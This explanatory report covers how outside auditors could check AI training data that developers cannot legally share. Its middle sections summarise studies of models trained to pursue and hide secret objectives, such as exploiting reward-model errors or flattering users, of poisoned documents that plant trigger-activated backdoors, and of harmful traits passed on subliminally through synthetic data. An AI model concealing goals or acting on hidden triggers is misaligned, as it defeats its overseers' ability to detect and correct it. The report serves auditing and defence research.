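# How Outside Safety Researchers Can Audit AI Training Data That Cannot Legally Be Shared

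## What is in a training corpus, and what would an auditor check in it?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text from a very large number of examples. Its training corpus is the full collection of those examples, from web text to the data that developers use in later fine-tuning. The corpus affects what the model knows, how it writes and how it responds when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

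An auditor is a person or organization outside the developer that checks claims about a model or its data. Auditors may be academics, government institutes or specialist firms, and most work with only the finished model. Developers rarely show them the corpus and often could not lawfully hand it over. Much of the material, such as copyrighted books, private conversations and licensed archives, is non-redistributable, meaning its holder may possess or use it but may not lawfully pass it on.

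### How developers train a model, and on what data

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token a little better. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

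Post-training makes the pretrained model useful, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on written examples of good responses. In preference tuning, they supply pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and train the model to favor answers like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that earned high scores. The grader can be another model or a program that runs the code the model wrote.

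Many developers now add a midtraining stage, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Its data are more specialised, with a good deal of code, mathematics and instructions mixed with some general text. Each stage typically uses less data than the one before it.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 family of models, which is rare. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what went into each stage. The post-training total below comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

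| Stage of Olmo 3 | Data | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics | 5.93 trillion |
| Midtraining | The best pretraining text, plus maths and code problems, questions and answers, instructions | 100 billion |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model |
| Post-training | Sample responses, pairs of better and worse answers, tasks with a scoring method | 45 billion |

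Post-training data accounts for less than 1% of these tokens, but developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse some of them. An auditor who received only the web text would miss this data. In reinforcement learning, the developer stores the tasks and the scoring method, but the model generates its answers during training, and those answers are available later only if someone kept the logs.

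Most of a training corpus is web text. *SwaFlow* (2026), which used Olmo 3's pretraining data to train other models, reports that 76% of that data comes from Common Crawl (a non-profit archive of web pages), about 14% from scientific PDFs, 7% from code, and most of the rest from mathematics. English wiki pages make up 0.04%.

Document counts are harder to find than token counts, but one open dataset allows an estimate. *Diffract* (2026) gives the size of a midtraining collection for the earlier OLMo 2 as 832.6 billion tokens in 710.8 million documents, or about 1,170 tokens per document. At that ratio, 10 trillion tokens would be more than eight billion documents. An auditor who spent one second on each would need about 270 years, so any check of a whole corpus has to be automated.

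Ten trillion tokens is a realistic figure for a commercial model, and probably a low one. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form, where the top bracket for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports text in that bracket, along with more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The bracket has no upper limit, so the true amount of text could be 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. The sources include Common Crawl, pages collected by OpenAI's crawler, private datasets from partners, users' conversations with ChatGPT, text from earlier GPT models and material that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same bracket for text and lists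 some sources that OpenAI's does not, including physical texts the company acquired and data from its employees' use of internal models.

### What a data-level cause is

Suppose a chatbot keeps giving the wrong closing time for a museum. The museum changed its hours years ago, but dozens of travel sites copied the old ones, and those pages are in the training corpus. The copied pages are a data-level cause, meaning something in the training corpus that produces the model's behavior. The same wrong answer could come from a search tool that returned an outdated page, or from a guess. The user would see the same output in each case, but each cause needs a different fix.

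The contents of the training data can mislead developers too. Ettinger and colleagues note that midtraining data sometimes contain the questions researchers later use to test a model. Meaningless rewards during reinforcement learning can then raise test scores as much as correct rewards do, so a training method can look effective even though it has taught the model nothing new.

### Five kinds of claim

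Auditors' questions about training data concern five kinds of claim, and evidence that settles one kind may be useless for another.

A **presence claim** is the claim that given material is in the corpus, and one verified match is enough to prove it. A safety researcher might ask whether the corpus contains questions from a test the developer uses to measure dangerous abilities. If it does, the model's score may reflect memory more than ability.

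An **absence claim** is the claim that given material, such as instructions for making a virus spread more easily, is not in the corpus. A single match disproves the claim, but proving it requires searching the entire corpus for every form the material might take, including translations, paraphrases and scanned pages. Developers hedge these claims. OpenAI describes measures "intended to avoid or remove" illegal content, which "may include" keyword rules, automated classifiers and hash-matching (comparing the digital fingerprints of files with those of known illegal ones). The company gives no figure for how much illegal content these measures missed.

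A **composition claim** is a claim about how much of the corpus is of a given kind. An auditor might want to know what share of the fine-tuning examples came from older AI models, since a new model can pick up their faults as well as their skills. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra but gives no quantities. Even an honestly reported percentage needs a stated unit. Code makes up 6.9% of Olmo 3's pretraining data by the published weights, but about 8.2% by the token counts in *SwaFlow*, which used different software to split the text into tokens.

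A **causal claim** is a claim that particular data produced a particular behaviour, for example that flattering answers in the preference data taught a model to agree with users who describe delusions. Finding such answers in the corpus would not show that they caused the behaviour. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) provides a small example of this problem. It counts how often certain phrases occur in the training data of open models, but its counts for the preference data include both the better and the worse answers, so they don't show whether training encouraged or discouraged the phrases.

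Finally, an **identity claim** is the claim that the corpus shown to the auditor is the one used to train the model in question. The safety risk is that the developer could show a tidier version of the data behind the model that the public uses. Every other finding depends on this claim, because searching the wrong corpus would not show what the model was trained on.

Mismatches also arise when nobody is hiding anything. The larger Olmo 3 model stopped pretraining after 5.5 trillion tokens, so it never trained on roughly 7% of the published pretraining data. *SwaFlow* reports that the published web text marks duplicate passages for deletion but doesn't explain how to apply the marks. It kept the marked passages, so its copy differs from the one that trained the Olmo models. *Who Put the I in AI?* had to approximate phrase counts for OLMo 2's pretraining data using a related dataset, Dolma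 v1.7. Careful researchers run into these mismatches even with open data, so an auditor of a secret corpus should expect them too.

### Technical arrangements and legal routes

Four technical arrangements could let an auditor test such claims while the corpus stays with its holder.

- A data enclave is a controlled environment where researchers analyse data they cannot take away. EU law calls it a secure processing environment.
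- A remote query interface is a service that answers set kinds of question about a corpus without showing the corpus. Infini-gram, the index that supplied some of the phrase counts in *Who Put the I in AI?*, works this way for open datasets of up to 2.6 trillion tokens.
- Substitute data take the place of the corpus in a study. They can be an open corpus of similar make-up or a synthetic proxy, which is artificial data made to resemble the original.
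- Proofs about the corpus use cryptography or special hardware to convince an auditor that a statement about the data is true, without revealing the data.

An auditor also needs permission to use the data, which comes from a legal route such as the EU's Digital Services Act, the EU's AI Act, a court order in a lawsuit or a voluntary agreement with the developer. The legal route determines who may examine a corpus and for what purpose, and the technical arrangement determines what that person can find out. The two can be combined in many ways. For example, a judge could order a company to admit an expert to a data enclave, and the company could open the same enclave to a university by contract. A strong legal right can still produce a weak audit if it allows the auditor only a few queries.

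### How much outsiders can see now

AI companies publicly disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier, although the 2025 index changed most of the indicators and made some stricter. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data. The five indicators in that category cover the size of the data, the mix of languages, the mix of subject areas, whether any third party has direct access, and whether outsiders could replicate the dataset from its description. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met none of the five, while IBM met all of them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to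 measure its model's capabilities.

IBM's score suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. Wan and colleagues also note that companies facing copyright lawsuits have reason not to disclose what they trained on.

The index covers models that were current in May 2025, and the law has since forced some further disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose 12 categories of information about training data, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents in response. The EU goes further by setting an official template for developers' public summaries. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the template requires general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and an account of how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal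 content. To protect trade secrets, it asks for sizes only in broad ranges and for different levels of detail by source, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The number of summaries has grown quickly. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five as of 12 January 2026. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, listed 80 on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, though many come from the same few companies. The group believes another 46 models need a summary but lack one. It grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary earned a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's earned a C and a D+. Developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, earned the best grades.

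The gaps in the summaries matter more to an auditor than the grades. When EU enforcement began in August 2026, the group reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but didn't give the version. Common Crawl's archives are public, so anyone who knew the version could look up which pages the developer had started from. The group also found it hard to tell which models a given summary covers. OpenAI's summary, for example, applies to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

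A summary is the developer's own account, and checking it requires access to the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how outside evaluators work with leading AI companies and concluded that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data. Most get the same access as an ordinary customer. The deepest access reported in the paper consisted of testing through the company's interface, some internal documents, the model's intermediate reasoning, versions of the model without its usual refusals, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points. Developers decide whether to grant any of this, and evaluators seldom have more than a few weeks to use it.

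## What does the corpus show that the model alone does not?

An auditor who has only the finished model can still learn something about its training data. Models usually predict text they trained on slightly better than new text, which is the basis for membership inference tests. They also sometimes repeat training text word for word, which is the basis for extraction tests. Either test can support a claim that particular text was in the training data, but not a claim that it was absent, and neither shows how the data affected the model's behavior.

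### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training corpus. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. A low loss proves little by itself, because any good model can predict a standard software license well. Stronger tests therefore estimate what the loss would have been if the model had never trained on the text.

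One of the strongest, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, works as follows.

1. The tester trains many "reference models" of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of text. About half of them will have trained on any given document.
2. The tester measures every reference model's loss on the document. This gives one range of values for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
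3. The tester measures the target model's loss on the same document and calculates which of the two ranges it fits better.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this test on a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained over 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using pools of up to 100 million web texts. They measured the test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect test 1. When the target model had made one pass through a normal amount of data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the data made the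 test easier, and one model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

These results are close to a best case for the tester. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack, and no outside auditor could train 128 copies of a commercial model. Training reference models also requires text that resembles the corpus, which an auditor of a secret corpus may not have. Tests without reference models require less computation but often do little better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for such tests, but they compared older texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so a test could score well just by distinguishing old writing from new.

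The signal is weak because large models are trained on most documents only a few times, among many others. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that texts inside and outside a corpus are largely of the same kinds, so they are hard to tell apart. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), some researchers now test whole datasets instead, adding up the weak signals from many documents. An auditor would therefore have a better chance of detecting a newspaper's archive than a single article from it.

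### Extraction

Extraction means prompting a model until it reproduces text from its training data. In the standard procedure, a researcher takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models of 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The low figure for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence of how much that model had memorized, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter.

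A long match between a model's output and a text is strong evidence that the text was in the corpus, but short matches can mislead. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the paper's method could not support that figure. The method counted matches of only five words, while Cooper puts the accepted minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pooled matches from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contained, and the prompts included detailed plot summaries that often repeated phrases from the book. Cooper still finds it plausible that fine-tuning could expose a great deal of memorized text.

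Length is a rule of thumb, and a comparison with text the model cannot have seen gives a firmer standard. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, start from the probability that a model will generate a passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × … × P(last token given all before it)

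The prompt is the same kind of prompt throughout, and each probability also depends on it. The tester calculates this score for the suspect passage and for N control passages. The controls must come from the same kind of source and have the same length and format, but must not be in the corpus. For a Wikipedia article, they could be articles written after the model's training ended. The tester then calculates

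p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect passage) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. A tester who claims memorization only at that level has at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a comparable passage that was not in the training data.

Comparing a model's output on passages inside and outside its training data shows how many apparent extractions could be predictable text rather than memorization. When Cooper and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, it correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages outside it, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. The comparison can also detect memorization that ordinary prompting would miss. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probability as low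 as 10⁻²⁷ was sometimes high enough to show that the model had memorized a passage from a book, even though nobody could run enough prompts to see the passage appear. This test requires the model's exact probabilities, which the commercial interfaces Ahmed and colleagues studied did not provide.

Failure to extract a passage from a model is not evidence that the passage was absent from the corpus. Models memorize only some of their training data, and they may have memorized a passage that no known prompt brings out. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' membership test rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Yet even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Suppose a developer says it removed all instructions for making a virus spread more easily. An auditor could run extraction and membership tests on a thousand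 such documents, find nothing, and still have little reason to believe the claim.

### The auditing game

Auditors usually care more about what a model does than about which texts it has seen. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem that researchers had planted in a model. The researchers first taught the model about errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to keep this goal secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts through an interface, did not.

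*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game among studies that treat detecting deception as a question of access. But the game cannot show which kind of access mattered, because the winning teams had both the weights and the data and the losing team had neither. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

AI agents can replay the game many times without remembering the answer, so researchers can use them to compare tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, and a search engine that searched the training data by meaning were key to winning.

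Better interpretability tools have since made the data less necessary in this game. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates the numbers inside a model into English. Agents using it could find the root cause of the planted problem without seeing the training data, so the game is weak evidence that an auditor needs the corpus.

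*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) makes a stronger case for the data. It studies customers who fine-tune a company's model on their own examples, sometimes to remove its safeguards. An AI agent judged whether each of 13 fine-tuned models was malicious. Eight were, although filters that checked one training example at a time had found nothing wrong. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. The AUC here is the probability that a malicious model gets a higher risk score than a harmless one.

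| What the agent could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompts to the original and fine-tuned models | 0.563 |
| The fine-tuning data | 0.849 |
| Both | 0.788 |
| Both, plus a safety test it could adapt to what it found in the data | 0.865 |

Prompting alone did little better than chance because several of the models misbehaved only in response to a particular phrase or code. The agent could learn it from the data and then try it on the model. Adding tools did not always help, partly because they also made the agent more suspicious of some harmless models. Even with every tool, the agent caught only 56.2% of the malicious models when the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of audits.

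The experiment is a limited guide to auditing a whole corpus. The agent never had the models' weights, so the experiment compares reading the data with prompting the models. Fine-tuning datasets are also small enough for an agent to sample or summarize in full, which is far harder with trillions of tokens of web text.

Auditors can also miss hidden behaviors when they have a model's weights. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country, and trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model and could submit ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent used ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue, which didn't require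 the weights. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than this one. None of the agents had the training data, so the benchmark cannot show how much it would have helped.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information about training data as separate from access to the model, and these results support that separation. Goyal and colleagues have a method that could measure the value of each. They varied how much access to a model's internals, how many queries and how much computing power an auditor had across three tasks, and found that the most useful resource depended on the task. They did not vary access to the training corpus, but say their procedure could include other resources.

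At Anthropic, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built suggested that the model was treating these users as native speakers of the other language. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. The model's internals suggested where to look, but the researchers needed the data to find the faulty examples.

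### Experiments that trace behavior to data

The most direct evidence that data causes a behavior comes from changing the data and training again. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* with "poisoned" documents, which an attacker plants to give a model a hidden flaw. In their main experiment, the flaw was harmless. The model wrote gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger and behaved normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data.

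Adding 100 poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The result may not hold for the largest commercial models, which are far larger than those tested.

A share that small would not show up in any reasonable claim about the corpus's composition, and random sampling would probably miss it too. At the 1,170 tokens per document estimated earlier, the largest model's 260 billion tokens would be about 220 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. Testing the model is no easier if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. An auditor would need to search the whole corpus with some idea of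 what to look for.

Removing data can also change a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of a pretraining corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did as well as others on unrelated tasks. It was also hard to teach them the missing material through further training, but they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

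Such experiments matter to an auditor because a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may never have learned the material, or may have learned it but refuse to answer. In the second case, a user who gets past the refusals could recover the knowledge. Evidence that the developer filtered the corpus well would make the first explanation more likely, but the auditor would still need to test the model.

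Text about AI can also affect how an AI behaves. To create half of the models in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents per behavior. The documents described tests in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. None was an example conversation, yet the model adopted the behavior when a prompt told it that it was PRISM-4. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained on more text about misbehaving AIs misbehaved more often, and those pretrained on more text about well-behaved AIs misbehaved less often.

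An auditor looking for the source of deceptive behavior should therefore search for examples of deception and also for news reports, fiction and research papers about deceptive AI, which could contribute too. The experiments do not show how much this text affects any particular commercial model, since developers also shape behavior heavily in post-training.

### Causes that a reader cannot see

In the cases so far, an auditor with the corpus and enough time could in principle find the documents responsible. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case where reading the data would not help. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with an obvious link to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student also became fond of owls, although its training data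 contained only numbers. Harmful traits could spread this way too. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared the same starting model, but generally not when their starting models differed.

This probably happens because two copies of a model have nearly the same parameters. When one copy trains on the other's outputs, even meaningless ones, its parameters move toward the other's, and it picks up the trait. A person or an unrelated AI model reading the numbers would see no pattern referring to owls.

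Egler and colleagues included a version of this among their eight malicious models, using number sequences from a teacher that behaved harmfully. Their agent detected it less often than any other attack. The numbers themselves showed no sign of the attack, and when the agent did detect it, this was often because the wording of the prompts looked suspicious.

Auditors who only read the corpus can therefore miss a real cause in the data. They also need records of which model generated each part of the synthetic data and whether that model shares a starting point with the one under audit. A developer's public summary might name the older models the developer used, as OpenAI's does for GPT-6 Astra, but an auditor would need to know which examples each model generated. The auditor could then test those models for the same trait.

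### Data attribution and controlled retraining

To test a causal claim, an auditor can start with data attribution, which estimates which training examples most influenced a given output and can narrow billions of documents to a short list. A common form, the influence function, works in four steps.

1. The auditor picks an output to explain, such as a reply that encourages a user's delusion.
2. A program calculates the output's gradient, which records how a small change to each parameter would make that output more or less likely.
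3. The program calculates the same kind of gradient for each training example. This shows how training on the example pushes the parameters.
4. The program compares the two. If an example pushes the parameters in a direction that makes the output more likely, it gets a high score.

In symbols, the influence of a training example x on an output y is approximately

influence(x, y) ≈ g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

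where g(y) and g(x) are the two gradients. H is a table describing how the model's total training loss curves as the parameters change, and it corrects for the fact that some parameters are easier to move than others. A full version would have a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers use approximations. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To reduce the cost, they used a word search to select promising training passages before calculating gradients.

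The score predicts what would happen if the developer gave an example slightly more or less weight. It can be wrong when the change in weight is large, and when a behavior comes from thousands of similar documents, each of them may get a low score. A word search can also discard the real cause before the program scores it, which is a particular danger with subliminal learning.

Controlled retraining tests the prediction directly.

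1. The auditor states which data they think caused the behavior.
2. The developer prepares two versions of the training data that differ only in the suspect material. Neutral text usually replaces what they remove, so that both versions are the same size.
3. The developer trains a model on each version with the same settings, and repeats the process with different random seeds (the numbers that determine details such as the order of the data).
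4. The auditor runs the same tests on all the models. If the two groups differ by more than the seeds alone would explain, the suspect data had an effect.

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues followed this pattern. They trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents.

Few auditors could repeat that for a commercial model. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that measure, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model once, with its 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, takes about 50 times as much computing as the largest run by Souly and colleagues. A fair comparison would require several such runs.

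Researchers can use less compute by retraining a smaller model, though it may not behave like a large one, or by restarting training partway through. Souly and colleagues restarted training in other experiments with Pythia, an open model whose developers had published its code, intermediate versions and the saved state of its training program. A commercial developer would need to have kept the same records. Retraining is most practical when the suspected cause is in the fine-tuning data, because those datasets are small and the developer can start from the pretrained model. *AuditBench* used only 6,000 conversations to plant each behavior in the models that learned from examples.

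The methods in this section need different things from a developer, which limits the arrangements that could support them.

| Method | Training text | Access to the model | Computing | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The suspect text; the strongest tests also need a large pool of similar text | Loss or token probabilities | Low, or very high with reference models | A tentative presence claim |
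| Extraction | The suspect text and comparable text from outside the corpus | Prompts; probabilities make it more sensitive | Low to moderate | A strong presence claim if it succeeds |
| Searching the corpus | All of it, plus records of where it came from | None | Moderate | Presence, absence and composition claims; ideas about causes |
| Data attribution | All of it, or a well-chosen selection | Weights, to calculate gradients | High | A ranked list of possible causes |
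| Controlled retraining | All the data for the stage being repeated | The starting weights and training settings | High for fine-tuning, extreme for pretraining | A causal claim |

An auditor who has only the training text can search for a possible cause but needs the model's weights to calculate its influence. The weights alone aren't enough either, because the auditor would have no training examples to score. An auditor could do the calculation in a data enclave that held both, if the developer also supplied enough computing power. Researchers can practice the full sequence on open models whose corpora are public. For a closed model, the developer could run the attribution or retraining itself and report the result, but the auditor would have to verify that the developer used the right model and data.

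## Which laws stop a developer from sharing its corpus?

Most of the methods in the table above need the training text, and a developer usually cannot just send a copy. Five kinds of law can prevent this: copyright, data protection, contract, trade secrets and the criminal law on child sexual abuse material. A single document can fall under several of them. For example, a forum post about someone's illness is both the writer's copyrighted text and personal data about health, and the developer may have licensed it from the forum's owner on condition that no outsider sees it.

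Copyright mainly restricts copying and sharing works, while data protection law restricts almost anything a person can do with personal data, including looking at it. An auditor can sometimes check a claim about the corpus without doing anything the law forbids.

### Copyright in the EU

Copyright gives authors control over copying their work, distributing it and making it available to the public. It doesn't cover reading the work or facts about the text, so an auditor can publish how many times a phrase occurs in a corpus without asking permission. But computers copy text to analyze it. An auditor who loads a million news articles onto a server makes a million copies, and each one needs the owner's permission or a legal exception.

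*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) created two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. This definition covers most of what an auditor would do with a corpus, from counting phrases to searching for questions from a safety test.

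The first exception, Article 3 of the directive, allows research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and archives, to copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for scientific research. They must store the copies securely and may keep them for research, "including for the verification of research results".

Article 3 permits copying and extraction but not sharing the copies. A university may keep a corpus to rerun an analysis, but Article 3 gives it no right to send that corpus to another university.

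The exception also excludes many auditors. To count as a research organization, a body must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes, so a commercial audit firm would not normally qualify. A company with decisive influence over the organization must not get preferential access to its results, so a university lab could lose its status if a developer controlled it and saw its findings first.

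Mining also requires lawful access to the works. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, this includes access under a contract, such as a subscription, and access to content that is freely available online. If a developer invited a university to mine its corpus, it would be unclear whether the university had lawful access to every work in it, especially any the developer had pirated. Where access is lawful, publishers cannot forbid the mining by contract, because Article 7 makes such terms unenforceable.

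The second exception, in Article 4, is open to anyone for any purpose (Reed Smith, 2024), but rightholders can opt out. Website owners usually do so with an instruction that crawlers can read. Users of Article 4 may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires, and contracts can override the exception. A commercial auditor could therefore rebuild and analyze part of a developer's web data, but would have to leave out every site that had opted out. Those sites may still be in the developer's corpus if the developer collected them before the opt-out or ignored it.

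Germany's version of Article 3 comes closer to what an auditor needs. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act, in the translation on the Federal Ministry of Justice's website, lets non-commercial researchers show their copies to "a specifically delimited circle of persons for their joint scientific research" and to individual third persons who monitor the quality of the research. This access must end when the joint research or the quality check ends. Research organizations and heritage institutions may keep their copies, with appropriate security, for as long as the research or the check requires. Section 60g stops rightholders from using contracts to block any of this.

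The right belongs to the researchers who made the copies, so a commercial developer could not use it to show its corpus to an auditor. The right is more useful when a non-profit has compiled the data, as with LAION, a German association that builds image datasets for AI training. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying photos from a stock-photo website. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim and found that LAION could rely on section 60d, according to Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*. A higher court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. LAION could presumably show its copies to someone checking the quality of LAION's research. It is less clear that section 60d would cover a safety audit of a company's model trained on LAION's data, since the audit would be checking the company's work.

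These rules may change, because the EU is reviewing the directive. ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies of sciences and humanities, has urged lawmakers to at least preserve Article 3. The European Commission is also consulting on a harmonized copyright exception for research (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no separate exception for text mining. Researchers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the work.

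The main precedents for research on large collections are two decisions by a federal appeals court in New York. *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned a digital library that universities had built from more than ten million scanned works. Anyone could search the full text, but for most books in copyright the results showed only the page numbers where a term appeared and how often it appeared. The court held that copying whole books to build this search tool was fair use. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), it ruled the same way on Google's book search, which also displayed short snippets. Google had limited the snippets so that users could not piece together a substantial part of a book.

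The two decisions support non-consumptive research, in which a computer analyzes text without anyone reading or displaying substantial parts of it. An auditor who searches a corpus for the questions in a safety test and reports only the number of matches could argue that this use is non-consumptive. Reading thousands of whole documents to look for signs of deception would be harder to defend on this ground.

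In the Google decision, the court also allowed Google to give participating libraries digital copies of the books they had lent for scanning, on the understanding that the libraries would use the copies lawfully. But each library received copies only of books it already held, whereas an auditor who received a developer's corpus would get millions of works for the first time.

Judges have since applied fair use to AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude models on books was fair use, but he judged the stored copies separately. He found it fair for Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought and discard the paper originals, partly because there was no evidence that it had shown, shared or sold the scans outside the company. He rejected the fair use defense for pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic settled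 the case by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

This ruling could lead a developer's lawyers to advise against giving an auditor copies of scanned books, because one of the facts that helped Anthropic was that it had kept its copies in-house. A settlement can also hurt auditors if it requires the developer to destroy infringing files, which may be the best record of what its older models trained on.

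*Kadrey v. Meta*, from the same week, is more encouraging for auditors. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence in that case but warned that AI training could often be unlawful if it flooded the market with competing works. An audit would not have that effect, since a report about a corpus does not compete with the books in it. But neither ruling concerned an outside audit, so a developer that shares text for one takes a legal risk of unknown size.

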